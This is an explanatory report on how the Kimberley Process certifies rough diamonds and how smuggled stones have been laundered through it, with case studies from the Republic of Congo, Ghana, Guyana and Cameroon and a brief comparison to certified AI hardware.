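# Origin laundering in certification schemes: the Kimberley Process, conflict minerals and certified AI hardware

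## How a certificate-of-origin scheme works and what laundering means

Origin laundering means giving goods from an excluded source the papers of an accepted one, so that a seller can pass the goods off as legitimate. The papers may be forged, but often a government office issued them without knowing, or without asking, where the goods came from.

Origin laundering is profitable where buyers cannot tell a good's source by looking at it and must rely on a document. Rough diamonds are a well-recorded case. Since 2003, states in the Kimberley Process (KP) have traded them only with one another and only with certificates. In *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, the Belgian research institute IPIS reports that people keep proposing the scheme as a model for other goods, including critical minerals and gold, but argues that it conceals problems more than it resolves them. Designers of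 certified AI hardware also have reason to study the scheme. A proof-checking device runs a program only after checking a proof that the program meets its specification. Someone dealing with such a device over a network would know it only through a signed certificate, and would depend on the care of whoever signed it.

### Where the Kimberley Process came from

The Kimberley Process (KP) grew out of the civil wars of the 1990s, especially those in Angola and Sierra Leone. The rebel groups UNITA in Angola and the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone paid for weapons with diamonds that they mined themselves or took from diggers in the territory they held. In June 1998 the UN Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. Van Bockstael, who long served among the KP's technical experts, recalls in *Why Kimberley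 Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout* that the first version of that certificate was little more than a photocopied form and was easy to forge.

Better certificates would not have solved the problem, because stones from different sources were mixed before the certificates were issued. In March 2000 a United Nations panel under Robert Fowler, Canada's ambassador to the UN, published what is now called the Fowler Report, which made the trade notorious. Almost anyone in Angola could then legally own, buy or sell diamonds. Five licensed buyers worked through large numbers of sub-contractors, most of whom earned a commission and so had a financial reason not to worry about where a stone came from. The sub-contractors sent their purchases to Luanda, the capital, and the stones left the country under official certificates of origin. By then, the panel wrote, nobody could tell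 which stones came from UNITA's areas and which from the government's. The panel also had information it considered credible that a dealer in South Africa was mixing Angolan stones into the output of small licensed mines and exporting them all as South African. Both of these methods of origin laundering predate the Kimberley Process.

The amount of money at stake is uncertain. The KP Civil Society Coalition, in *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013), put conflict diamonds at up to 15 per cent of a world output worth $10 billion a year in the mid and late 1990s. UN figures for the two best-known rebel movements are much lower, though still enough to keep an army in the field. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported a UN panel's estimate that UNITA smuggled at least $300 million worth of diamonds in 1999, and estimates of the RUF's annual income ranged from $25 million to $125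 million. Together these sums are some 3 to 4 per cent of the same output, but the UNITA figure is a minimum and neither figure includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Sierra Leone's case supplied the argument for a worldwide scheme, because one country's reliable certificate does little good if the same stones can leave under a neighbour's name. After a second Security Council embargo in July 2000, the government there introduced a far better certificate, with numbered security paper, an electronic database, digital photographs of each package and a confirmation from the importing country. A panel of experts, whose findings circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), called the new system "foolproof once diamonds enter the formal system", but pointed out that the RUF rebels did not need the formal system. Most of their stones left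 through Liberia, which had no comparable control. Belgium had recorded imports of 33.6 million carats of "Liberian" diamonds between 1995 and 1999. The highest estimates of Liberia's capacity did not exceed 150,000 carats a year, so the imports were about 45 times what the country could have mined. The panel thought that most of those stones had come from other countries and that many had never passed through Liberia.

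By May 2000, the campaign groups Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada had published reports on Angola and Sierra Leone, and the diamond industry feared a consumer boycott. That month South Africa invited the main producing and trading states, the industry and the campaigners to the mining town of Kimberley. In Resolution 55/56 of 1 December 2000, published as *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2001), the UN General Assembly asked for a "simple and workable" international certification scheme that would rest mainly on national schemes, meet agreed minimum standards and respect the sovereignty of states. These conditions shaped much of the scheme described below, which started on 1 January 2003.

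### One parcel, from river gravel to Antwerp

A chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a good between its source and its buyer. It is much harder to keep for diamonds dug from river gravel than for diamonds mined from pipes of kimberlite, the volcanic rock that brings them to the surface. A company mine on a kimberlite pipe has one fence and one gate. But over long periods, rivers wash away some of the rock and scatter its diamonds through gravel beds, called alluvial deposits, where a person can dig with a sieve and a pan.

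*The Key to Kimberley*, by Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness, describes how Ghana's system worked in 2004, the year after the Kimberley Process began. The state owned all minerals in the ground, and anyone who wanted to dig needed a licence. Diggers sold to licensed local buyers, who had to be Ghanaian. Each official purchase required a voucher in triplicate with the seller's name and registration number, the weight in carats and the price. About a thousand people held buying licences, and some 200 of them were active.

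The local buyer took the stones to Accra, the capital, and sold them to one of eight licensed exporters, all with offices in the same building. The exporters had to bring dollars in through the central bank and deposit them with a state company, the Precious Minerals Marketing Company, which paid the seller. The same company kept the stones under lock, inspected and valued them, collected an export tax of 2 per cent and issued the KP certificate. The diamonds then travelled in a tamper-resistant container. The KP's rules also encourage the exporting office to e-mail the importing office before the shipment with the weight, the value, the importer's name and the certificate's serial number.

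If the parcel was bound for Antwerp, it next came under European law. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) forbids the import of rough diamonds unless a participant's authority has validated the certificate, the seals are unbroken and the certificate clearly identifies the consignment. The importer must submit the container and certificate together to a designated authority. Officials there may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open. If everything is in order, they confirm the certificate within ten working days; otherwise they detain the shipment. Every KP participant must also ensure that a confirmation of receipt is sent to the exporting office, with the certificate number, the number of parcels and the carat weight.

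This procedure is careful from the exporter's office onward, and the two campaign groups praised Ghana's handling of cash as a model for other producers, but they were much less satisfied with the early steps. Akwatia, the main diamond town, had an informal market nicknamed the "Belgian Market", open on Thursdays and Sundays, where stones changed hands without paperwork. Ghana kept no chain of custody from the artisanal diggings to the point of export. In Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the two groups also found good records close to the border, but stones could not be traced back more than one or two transactions.

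### What the certificate covers

The KP's founding text, the core document, is annexed to the European regulation and defines conflict diamonds as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict" against legitimate governments, with reference to UN resolutions. The definition leaves out diamonds that are stolen, smuggled to avoid tax, or used to fund a government's own violence. Campaigners and parts of the industry have long wanted a broader definition, but the KP's members again ended their annual meeting in December 2026 without agreeing on new wording, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The scheme's controls still have to cover all rough diamonds in international trade, because nobody can tell a conflict diamond from another smuggled diamond by looking at it.

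The certificate itself is, in the core document's words, "a forgery resistant document with a particular format" that identifies a shipment as compliant. Every certificate must carry:

- the title "Kimberley Process Certificate" and a set sentence declaring that the shipment's handling followed the scheme's rules
- a unique number with the issuing country's two-letter code
- the dates of issue and expiry
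- the names of the issuing authority, the exporter and the importer
- the number of parcels, their weight in carats and their value in US dollars
- the customs code for the type of diamond
- the country of origin, if all the stones come from the same country
- the exporting authority's validation

An official in Antwerp can check the weight, value and number of parcels with a scale and an experienced eye. The country of origin is a claim about the stones' past, so the official has to rely on the issuer, the body whose signature makes the certificate valid. Nothing on the list ties the shipment to a particular mine or digger, and a description of the stones' quality is optional.

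The list also does not tie the certificate to any particular stone. The core document defines a parcel as diamonds that are packed together and "not individualised", and a shipment as one or more parcels. The certificate therefore covers a quantity of diamonds, measured in carats and dollars. If someone swaps a few stones for others of similar weight and value, every figure on the certificate remains correct. This was a practical choice, since small stones can be worth a few dollars each and a shipment may hold thousands of them, but it means that only the seal on the container links the certificate to the diamonds inside.

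As Van Bockstael notes, a KP certificate is not by definition a certificate of origin. Before 2003 only mining countries issued certificates of origin. Under the KP, trading centres that mine nothing must certify their exports too, and their parcels often mix stones from several countries. Negotiators considered a separate "certificate of legitimacy" for non-mining countries but decided that all conflict-free shipments should carry the same kind of document. The core document distinguishes the country of origin, where the stones were mined, from the country of provenance, which is the last participant to export them. The certificate for a mixed parcel need not name a country of origin, and the buyer has only the assurance that each earlier shipment also had a certificate.

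These controls end when a cutter polishes the stone. The scheme applies only to diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the rough rounding of a stone before the polisher cuts its facets). A polished diamond crosses borders without a KP certificate, and any assurance its buyer gets comes from the industry's system of written warranties on invoices. Polishing also removes surface features that help an expert guess where a stone was found. Before the KP existed, the United Nations panel on Angola described dealers half-polishing UNITA's stones to hide their origin.

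### A closed club with national controls

The certificate is valuable because participants may not import rough diamonds from non-participants or export to them, so a producer outside the scheme loses nearly the whole legal market. This rule addresses the Liberian problem, because a neighbour that keeps no controls can no longer sell openly to Antwerp. It also gives the KP a penalty, which it used in 2004 when it removed the Republic of the Congo for failing to account for the origin of its exports. As an exception, a parcel may pass through a country on its way elsewhere without that country's certificate, provided that it leaves unopened.

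Nearly all countries that matter to the trade are now members. As of December 2026, the KP has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union and its 27 member states counted as one participant (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026). The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) includes large producers such as Botswana, Russia and Angola, as well as the trading centres of India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Wide membership strengthens the ban because outsiders have fewer places to sell. But it also increases the number of offices whose signature gives access to the whole market, and a dealer with stones from an excluded source needs papers from only one of them.

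Each state determines how carefully its own office works. The KP rests on a political commitment rather than a treaty, and states write its rules into their own law. The core document obliges each participant to establish internal controls, meaning its own system for tracking diamonds from mine or import to export. These controls should be "designed to eliminate the presence of conflict diamonds" from the participant's shipments. The document's guidance on how to do this consists mainly of recommendations, such as licensing every miner and dealer, having traders keep sales records for five years, and routing cash purchases through banks. Participants need only take these recommendations into account where appropriate. Review teams from other states, the industry and civil society visit by invitation. Even when there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, a review mission needs the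 country's consent.

National practice varies. In Guyana the mining authority, GGMC, checks the claim, the dredge licence, the trading licence and the royalty receipts, and the exporter swears an affidavit. Sierra Leone grants artisanal mining licences only to citizens and registered co-operatives, according to the trade publication Mining Journal. The National Minerals Agency's *Mineral Exporter's Licence* (2025) lists the requirements for the separate yearly licence that exporters need. Exporters receive a certificate only after they have paid their duties and a customs officer and a government mines monitor have watched the sealing of the parcel. The agency assures them that nobody will open the parcel again at the airport. The minister, the deputy minister and the ministry's permanent secretary are all signatories to the certificate, as the Kimberley Process' *Sierra Leone annual report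 2018* records, and a directorate of the agency keeps the certificates. These safeguards are real, but they consist largely of checks on paperwork, which is only as reliable as the first buyer's record of the first seller. Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness warned in 2004 that without sound internal controls the certificates would amount to "a system of registered letters between countries". Such a system can guarantee that a parcel arrived unopened, but not that its declared origin is true.

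Each Kimberley Process participant designs its own certificate, because Resolution 55/56 had asked for a scheme based on national ones and several countries had their forms ready before 2003. At the last negotiating meeting, in Ottawa in early 2002, some delegates tried to agree on a common layout, but a long argument about the logo left no time for it. The logo then came too late to appear on the first certificates. Customs officers have complained ever since that the variety of designs makes counterfeits harder to spot. The European Commission must supply the authorities of EU member states with specimens of every participant's certificates, stamps and signatures.

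### Where a certificate can fail

A certificate can be false from the moment of issue. An exporting office may certify foreign stones as local production because a dealer deceived it, an official took a bribe or nobody asked where the stones came from. Later checks only compare the goods with the paper, and they will find a genuine document, an intact seal and the stated weight and value. Only the issuing country's internal controls can prevent this. The Luanda certificates of the 1990s failed in this way. The much more secure Sierra Leonean certificates would have failed too if rebel stones had reached the government's office with a plausible seller. The panel that admired the Sierra Leonean system acknowledged this risk when it urged the office to certify only diamonds from government-held areas.

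A certificate that was true when issued can also become false while the goods travel. Someone may open the container and replace or add stones, or a trader may receive a legitimate parcel, mix in other diamonds and apply for a new certificate to re-export them all. Seals, serial numbers and messages between the two customs offices protect the parcel in transit, but not after a dealer has lawfully opened it. The trading country must then check that the exports match the imports, so the European regulation requires "conclusive evidence" of lawful import before an authority issues a certificate for re-export.

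The remaining weak point is acceptance by the importing officer, who may mistake a forged, altered or expired certificate for a valid one, or let through a container whose contents do not match its certificate. The Kimberley Process' *Enforcement* page advises participants to examine certificates and to report reasonable doubts to the authorities concerned, the KP's chair and its monitoring group. How often officers find reason for doubt depends on how often they open the containers. The core document recommends that importing authorities open and inspect shipments, but European law lets them leave some sealed, and if a shipment breaks the rules through an honest mistake, officials may have the mistake corrected and release the stones.

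## Smuggled diamonds certified as local production

The simplest way to launder a diamond's origin needs no forgery. Someone carries foreign stones across a border without declaring them. A local trader sells them as the product of a domestic mine and records that origin on the sales slip. An official who cannot or will not check the claim countersigns the slip. The exporter then has valid local papers for the stones, and the export office issues a genuine certificate in which only the country of origin is false.

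The false claim of origin is made at the first recorded sale, where the seller's word is often the only evidence, and every later document repeats it. How long the fraud can continue depends a good deal on how much real local production there is to hide foreign stones among, and on how the certifying country counts it.

### The Republic of Congo

The Republic of Congo, or Congo-Brazzaville, had very little local production in which to hide smuggled diamonds. It lies across the Congo River from the much larger and diamond-rich Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and was already known as an outlet for its neighbours' stones. The KP still admitted it in 2003. Global Witness pointed out that candidates then only had to show that they had passed the required regulations, and that nobody assessed whether they enforced them.

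Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the country's output at about 50,000 carats a year. Balint-Kurti's *Congo Suspended From World* (2004) put its reported exports at 5.2 million carats a year, roughly a hundred times as much. A KP review mission visited between 31 May and 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. Abbey Chikane, a former KP chairman, led the team, which included experts from governments, campaign groups and the industry. IDEX Online reported that Chikane afterwards criticised the lack of controls on small mines and the scarcity of production and sales figures. A Congolese official agreed that producers and collectors ought to keep registers of origin, but said the problem was stones smuggled into the country. This came close to conceding the case against the government, which maintained that all the diamonds it exported came from its own mines.

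The mission did not believe this. It concluded in a confidential report, quoted in Balint-Kurti's *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say*, that almost all the exports had "entered the country without any official documentation whatsoever". The investigators accused the Congolese authorities of falsely certifying these stones as local.

The declared prices were also odd. Officials in the Republic of Congo valued gem-quality stones arriving in Switzerland at an average of 98 US cents a carat, when the market average for rough diamonds was $75.90. The investigators thought the aim was to evade tax and hide revenue. The market average somewhat exaggerates the gap, since the DRC, a likely source of many of the stones, earned only about $24 a carat on its official exports in 2003, but even that is more than twenty times the declared price. The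 98-cent average also cannot have applied to all of the Republic of Congo's exports. The country declared exports of $53.8 million between April 2003 and May 2004, or about $9 a carat at the reported volume.

Anyone who opened a parcel and compared the stones with the value on the certificate could have noticed the undervaluation. A spokesman for the Swiss economic affairs office told Balint-Kurti that his colleagues knew about it, were uneasy and had raised their concerns with the KP, but the Swiss authorities held that they could not refuse diamonds that came with the correct certificates. Most of the shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, which the investigators took as a way of avoiding the stricter controls in Antwerp. The other warning was in the KP's own trade statistics, which showed large exports without matching production or imports. According to Partnership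 Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2005), such anomalies were central to the decision to remove the country.

It is much less clear that these were conflict diamonds. The mission claimed only that nobody could guarantee they were not. Peace agreements had already been signed in Angola and the DRC, where Global Witness thought the stones came from. The head of the DRC's diamond regulator blamed the smuggling on lower taxes and laxer export controls across the river. Rebel factions were still active in the eastern DRC, so some of the stones may have paid for fighting, but most were probably ordinary contraband.

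The KP removed the Republic of Congo on 9 July 2004, a decision its government called arbitrary. Later that year, the KP's chair reported that the DRC's official exports had risen by a further $20 million a month after the KP tightened its rules in central Africa that summer, reaching $81 million in July (United Nations, *Lettre datée du 24 novembre 2004, adressée au Président de l'Assemblée générale*, 2004). This suggests that some stones mined in the DRC were now being exported officially from there instead of being smuggled out. The evidence is weak, though, because the DRC's exports had already grown by 62.5 per cent in 2003 and the removal came only in the second week of July.

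The Republic of Congo still had outlets for its diamonds while it was outside the KP. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million worth of rough diamonds from the country. Lebanon was also outside the KP by then, and KP rules do not prohibit trade between two non-members. They do prohibit members from trading with non-members, yet Global Witness' *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* counted nearly $8.3 million of such trade with the Republic of Congo in UN statistics for 2005 and 2006, although clerks may have confused the country with the Democratic Republic of Congo in some cases. According to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*, the KP readmitted the country at a meeting in Brussels in late 2007, after the country had convinced experts that its controls were tighter.

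### Ivorian stones with Ghanaian certificates

Foreign stones were much harder to spot in Ghana, which had real mines and exported about a million carats a year. In neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, a war that began in 2002 had left a rebel movement, the Forces nouvelles, in control of the diamond fields. The UN Security Council banned the export of Ivorian rough diamonds in December 2005 and had a five-member Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire investigate breaches. The group's *Report of the Group of Experts submitted pursuant to paragraph 9* (2006) describes its findings.

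At Bobi, near the town of Séguéla, the investigators saw diggers working an open pit with shovels and picks. Rebel soldiers controlled all the mining and had a camp for at least 50 men nearby. The KP's technical experts estimated that the rebel-held fields produced between 114,515 and 213,545 carats a year, which the investigators valued at $9 million to $23 million. The rebel movement's political leader denied that it profited directly. The stones still met the KP's narrow definition of conflict diamonds, and Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2006) described them as the only official conflict diamonds at the time.

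The most important dealers in Ivorian stones had moved to Ghana when the war broke out. Two Belgian brokers who had specialised in Ivorian goods became the largest exporters of Ghanaian diamonds, and the files of their Antwerp companies contained identity documents linked to the main dealers in Séguéla. One broker told the investigators that he had seen Ivorian dealers around the state marketing company's offices in Accra, but denied buying from them.

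Ghana's export figures also looked suspicious. Exports rose from 626,840 carats in 2000 to just over a million in 2005, although forecasters had expected a gradual decline, and the average price nearly doubled from about $17 to $33 a carat. The investigators thought that stones from Côte d'Ivoire and from Liberia, which was under its own UN ban, explained this better than Ghanaian mining did. The rise in price is better evidence of Ivorian stones than the rise in volume, because most of the extra carats appeared between 2000 and 2002, when the Ivorian war had barely started. Over the next three years the volume hardly grew, but the price rose by 60 per cent. An inflow of Ivorian stones would raise the average price, since they are similar in size to Ghana's and of higher quality, although rough diamond prices were also rising worldwide in 2004.

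The state company's innocent explanation to the investigators was that Ghanaians used to smuggle stones into Côte d'Ivoire and the war had kept those stones at home. It conceded that it could not prove its system was sound. Ghana appeared to derive its production figures from its exports and had no independent count at the mines, so comparing the two sets of figures could not reveal a discrepancy.

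Ghanaian officials had other chances to notice the smuggling. Campaigners had reported about a thousand licensed local buyers in 2004. When the investigators asked for the company's register, it listed only 19, although about 70 people a year were selling to the exporters. The company's valuers had flagged five shipments of suspicious origin since 2003, but the company returned all five to their owners without investigating or reporting them. In July 2006 officials in Dubai intercepted a parcel with a genuine Ghanaian certificate and concluded that the stones were not Ghanaian. That December, the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2006) reported that the officials had released the parcel to the importer without any real investigation.

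Sources disagree on how well valuers can tell Ghanaian diamonds from Ivorian ones by eye. Partnership Africa Canada wrote that the two are visibly different. The UN investigators found that valuers in Accra had difficulty telling them apart, and described the stones from Tortiya, the smaller Ivorian field, as very similar to Ghana's.

A KP team had visited Ghana in December 2005 but had still not finished its report eleven months later, when the members met in Botswana. With the UN findings now public, the members decided that for three months an independent expert supplied by the World Diamond Council, an industry body, must inspect all diamonds before they left Ghana. Ghana agreed to tighten its controls and to provide geological data so that reviewers could compare its exports with what the ground could yield. The KP planned a second visit for February 2007. IDEX Online reported that the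 KP would suspend Ghana if the smuggling had not stopped by the end of the three months.

Partnership Africa Canada, which had warned of the scheme's collapse only weeks earlier, now praised its "tough stand". But the measures targeted the certifying office, and the rebels still held their mines. In December the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire found that illicit exports were continuing, especially to Mali, which was not a KP member.

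### Venezuelan stones in Guyana's files

Venezuela belonged to the KP and its mines yielded an estimated 150,000 carats a year, but it had officially exported no diamonds since January 2005. Partnership Africa Canada blamed high taxes, currency controls and incompetent officials for driving the whole trade underground. The stones were contraband but not conflict diamonds as the KP defined them, because no rebel army was selling them. The group worried that rebels elsewhere could use the same gap.

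Partnership Africa Canada's *Triple Jeopardy* (2006) traces smuggled diamonds from the Venezuelan border town of Santa Elena to Boa Vista, Brazil, two hours away by road, and on to Georgetown, Guyana. A courier could fly the last stretch or cross a barely guarded river border. One of the group's researchers, posing as a buyer, visited a trader in Boa Vista whose licence Guyana had revoked. The trader had about 25,000 carats in a plastic grocery bag. He said he sent some 5,000 carats a week to Georgetown, where three firms handled his exports, and that perhaps 1,000 of those carats were Venezuelan.

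The group's best guess was that between 50,000 and 100,000 carats of Venezuelan stones entered Guyana's system each year. The lower figure is about what this one man claimed to send, so the estimate depends heavily on his claim. Global Witness wrote that Venezuelan stones also entered legal channels in Brazil. But stones on the Boa Vista route seem only to have passed through Brazil, since the town's mining office said that nobody had ever issued a KP certificate there.

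Venezuelan diamonds smuggled into Georgetown had to pass as Guyanese. From 2000 this was easy, because the mining authority, GGMC, had informally agreed to let traders export stones with their own purchase records when the miners' papers were missing. Declared production rose from 33,500 carats in 1998 to nearly 445,000 in 2004, without a rich new field or a new wave of miners to explain the increase. Much of it probably came from Guyanese stones that miners had previously smuggled out, but the same leniency let traders export Venezuelan stones as Guyanese.

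A new commissioner, Robeson Benn, ended the arrangement in early 2005. Every stone now needed a signed production sheet from the dredge (a pump that sucks up gravel for washing) that had found it. GGMC's clerks checked only whether each sheet agreed with the copy in that dredge's file. A second signature was supposed to confirm the quantities, but it could come from the claim holder's warden, an officer at a checkpoint or a policeman in a town on the way to the capital. Many of them signed without asking to see the diamonds, and the mines officers never weighed the stones.

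Partnership Africa Canada suspected that traders were registering "phantom dredges", machines that never ran and whose sheets recorded invented finds, but it had not found one. GGMC already had the information to expose any phantom dredges. Its field officers' weekly inspection reports covered about 300 working dredges, out of nearly 3,700 with licences. But nobody put the reports into the dredge files, so the clerks could not see that officers had never visited a supposedly productive dredge.

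GGMC did once stop a parcel because of the stones themselves. In early 2005 it held 10,942 carats belonging to Battle Green, one of Guyana's largest exporters. Benn said the parcel had too many large stones, which are more common among Venezuelan diamonds, although they come from the same rock formation as Guyana's. The owner blamed a letter from a rival denouncing the company, and said no exporter in Georgetown could have traced its stones with the records then in use. The company proved a source for about 2,500 carats and formally admitted it could not do so for the rest. It gave up a third of the diamonds, paid a fine of about $10,000 and stayed in business.

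### Cameroon and the Central African Republic

A decade later the embargoed stones came from the Central African Republic (CAR). Séléka, a coalition of rebel groups, captured the capital, Bangui, in March 2013, and from May the country could not legally export diamonds. Cameroon, which shares a border of some 900 kilometres with the CAR, had joined the KP in 2012. *From Conflict to Illicit* (Obale, 2016) reports on a field study for Partnership Africa Canada, whose researchers visited the mining and trading towns of eastern Cameroon and interviewed more than 40 people, including diggers, refugees, traders, exporters and the officials who ran the KP system.

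At Bombe Bakari, a mine on the river that forms the border, the site manager also bought stones from diggers who paddled over from the CAR every Thursday for the village market. He sold to a buying house in the town of Kentzou. Neither he nor his diggers had heard of the Kimberley Process. A licensed trader told the researchers that he sometimes went to Bangui to buy diamonds, using a travel document that listed his purpose as visiting family. When he sold the stones in Kentzou, he entered his licence number and their weight, value and origin on a purchase receipt. The buying house asked for no other proof, and after the sale the stones counted as Cameroonian.

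The exporters relied on the same receipts. The buyer for GEMS Africa, the largest buying house in the region, said he bought from anyone with a valid slip and had no duty to ask for more because he was not an enforcement official. He acknowledged that others traded in CAR diamonds but denied that his company did. All the company's papers for KP certification named mines in eastern Cameroon.

Cameroon's rules required diggers to record their finds, and local KP officers to inspect the mines, stamp every receipt and report production each month. These checks could have caught smuggled diamonds, but four officers covered a district of 15,884 square kilometres, and fewer than a tenth of the diggers had licences. One trader claimed that a regional officer could supply him with valid export papers; the officer denied any such dealings.

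The officers had also stopped reporting what the mines produced, because traders often held stones back for a while and the monthly output never matched the exports. The head office instead recorded each stone under the buying house that had first bought it, and reported these purchases, about 3,000 carats a year, to the KP as production. A CAR diamond sold in Kentzou was therefore counted as part of Kentzou's output. As in Ghana, comparing production with exports could no longer reveal smuggling.

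Many clues to the smuggling were still visible. The canoes came on the same day each week. Cameroon had licensed 36 buying houses, while the CAR, which produced about 366,000 carats in 2012, had eight. During the researchers' visit, GEMS Africa was preparing to send 2,000 carats to Dubai, two-thirds of Cameroon's normal annual output. The researchers saw no sign that KP officers checked the origin of the company's stones.

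Obale calls the CAR's stones conflict diamonds throughout. The term fits the KP's definition for stones that armed groups sold, but it is less certain for the rest. The embargo covered the entire country, regardless of who had dug or taxed the stones, and in 2016 the KP cleared several western areas, including Berbérati, a trading centre some 200 kilometres from the Cameroonian town of Batouri. A buyer in Kentzou could not tell whether the stones he was offered came from armed groups.

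Certification in Cameroon can account for only a small part of the CAR's missing diamonds. UN experts estimated that about 140,000 carats left the CAR illegally between May 2013 and October 2014. Cameroon's recorded exports in those months were roughly 5,000 carats. Even if all of them had come from the CAR, they would be less than 4 per cent of the smuggled total. Obale had expected the smuggling to show up as a jump in Cameroon's production or exports, but found none.

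Obale concludes that most of the stones cross Cameroon without being declared. Traders want to avoid Cameroon's 24.5 per cent export tax, and they tend to send the more valuable stones this way. The trader who bought in Bangui said that others got diamonds through Douala airport by bribing security staff. Some parcels travelled with forged Cameroonian certificates. Others probably received genuine papers in a producing country with lower taxes, likely the DRC or Côte d'Ivoire according to Obale. The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the sales in Kentzou, since it consists mainly of traders' accounts and the stones' absence from Cameroon's records. Better records at the Cameroonian mines would do little to stop this traffic, because inspectors in Cameroon could catch the stones only at the border or the airport. Kentzou had the only secured crossing along almost 200 kilometres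 of border.

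## Forged certificates, mixed parcels and re-export through trading centres

A rough diamond may cross several borders between the mine and the cutter. A dealer in Dubai might buy it from an African exporter, mix it with stones from elsewhere and sell it to Antwerp or India. Every export of rough diamonds needs its own certificate, so a smuggler who could not get papers in a producing country can try again at a later export. The smuggler can forge a certificate or hide the stones in a dealer's mixed parcel. A cutter can also polish them, after which the Kimberley Process no longer applies.

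### Forged certificates

In early 2016 customs officers in the United Arab Emirates inspected a shipment from Cameroon and doubted its papers. Brummer (2016), in *KP Calls for Vigilance Over Fake Cameroon Certificates*, reports that the Cameroonian authorities confirmed the certificate was forged. According to Obale, it was for 4,523 carats, about a year and a half of Cameroon's recorded output. Obale takes this as a sign of how many stones were crossing from the CAR. The parcel was only about 3 per cent of the UN experts' estimate for the CAR's smuggled stones, but Cameroon's own diggers could hardly have filled it.

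Two similar cases came to light that April. Customs officers in Hong Kong found a false certificate on a shipment declared as Sierra Leonean, and Sierra Leone's KP office confirmed that it was fake (Graff, 2016, *Fake KP Certificate Spotted in Hong Kong*). Within a week, a worried client sent the KP office in the Emirates a scanned Sierra Leonean certificate before importing the goods. That office asked Sierra Leone, which said it had not issued the document (IDEX Online, 2016, *KP Issues Fake Sierra Leone Certificate Warning*). The Kimberley Process has also warned the public about "a number of recent incidents" in which traders were shown false DRC papers, and has issued similar warnings for Angola, Malaysia and Ghana.

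Because each participant designs its own certificate, an officer can spot a forgery only with an up-to-date specimen from the issuing country, which may be a small producer whose certificates the officer rarely sees. Brummer (2015), in *AWDC Issues Alert over Fake Sierra Leone KP Certificate*, describes a forgery caught by Antwerp's Diamond Office, which checks the city's diamond imports and exports. The office caught it because it used a numbering system from 2014, had the wrong parcel number and had dotted lines unlike those on the real form. Someone who had never seen a current Sierra Leonean certificate would probably have missed these errors. A common layout would make such checks easier, but it would also give forgers a single design to perfect.

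Forgery is probably a minor route for laundering. Van Bockstael, in *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended*, counts 62 KP alerts about false certificates between 2015 and 2019, against some 302,000 genuine certificates, or about one in 4,900. Most of the false certificates never accompanied a diamond. They were computer files that swindlers posing as small producers sent to inexperienced dealers with an implausibly good offer. A US customs warning, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2014) passed on, describes a more elaborate version in which swindlers invited buyers to Sierra Leone and showed them fake diamonds with a matching false certificate. These frauds cheat the buyer but don't give any real stone a new origin.

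A common sign of such a swindle is that the seller already has a certificate before the deal is done. An authority can issue one only when it knows the importer's name and address, and in most countries only after the buyer has paid in full, so a certificate produced earlier is most likely forged.

Van Bockstael, who chairs the technical committee of the World Diamond Council, believes the low count is close to the truth. The argument rests on import confirmation. The importing office checks the shipment, detaches a section of the certificate, stamps and countersigns it, and returns it to the country named as the issuer. If the certificate is forged, that country receives a confirmation for a shipment it never sent. This should work well where both offices do their jobs and the importer has declared the goods, but it does not detect a genuine certificate that gives a false country of origin.

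### How a mixed parcel loses its history

A dealer in a trading centre can get a genuine certificate for smuggled stones without deceiving anyone in a producing country. In *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task*, a study of the diamond trade in the Central African Republic (CAR), Beevor (2024) explains that a KP certificate is valid for only one transaction. If a buyer in the Emirates imports diamonds from the CAR and sells them on to Antwerp, the Emirates issue a new certificate, and the buyer does not have to pass on the CAR's. If the parcel contains stones from several countries, the new certificate can list their origin as mixed.

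Dealers have good commercial reasons for mixing stones. A mine yields stones of many sizes, colours and qualities, while a cutter or jeweller usually wants one particular kind, wherever it was found. Dealers therefore buy parcels from several countries and sort the stones into new parcels. The KP's negotiators allowed this, reportedly as a concession to the industry.

In an invented example of origin laundering, a dealer in Dubai buys three parcels, each with a genuine certificate. Parcels A and B were declared accurately. Parcel C comes from a rebel-held mine in the CAR, but a trader sold it in Cameroon as local production, and the exporter declared it at a third of its market value.

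| Parcel | Origin on the certificate | True origin | Weight (carats) | Declared value | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Angola | Angola | 3,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| B | Sierra Leone | Sierra Leone | 2,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| C | Cameroon | CAR | 1,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | | 6,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

The dealer mixes the stones and sorts them by size. The larger stones, 1,500 carats, go to Antwerp, and the remaining 4,500 carats go to India. Each shipment contains stones from all three parcels and has a new Emirati certificate marked as mixed origin. The office in Dubai may run a mass balance, which checks that a dealer ships out no more than the dealer imported and held in stock. It would find that 6,000 carats came in and 6,000 went out.

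The officer in Antwerp sees that the shipment arrived from the Emirates. Unless the certificate lists the mining countries, it doesn't mention Cameroon, so the officer has no reason to ask how Cameroon's small mines produced 1,000 carats. If investigators later prove that parcel C came from the CAR, the old certificate may still be on file in Dubai, but nobody can use it to pick out the rebels' stones, which are now in two countries. The authorities can either stop both shipments, even though five-sixths of the stones in them are legitimate, or let the rebels' stones through with the rest.

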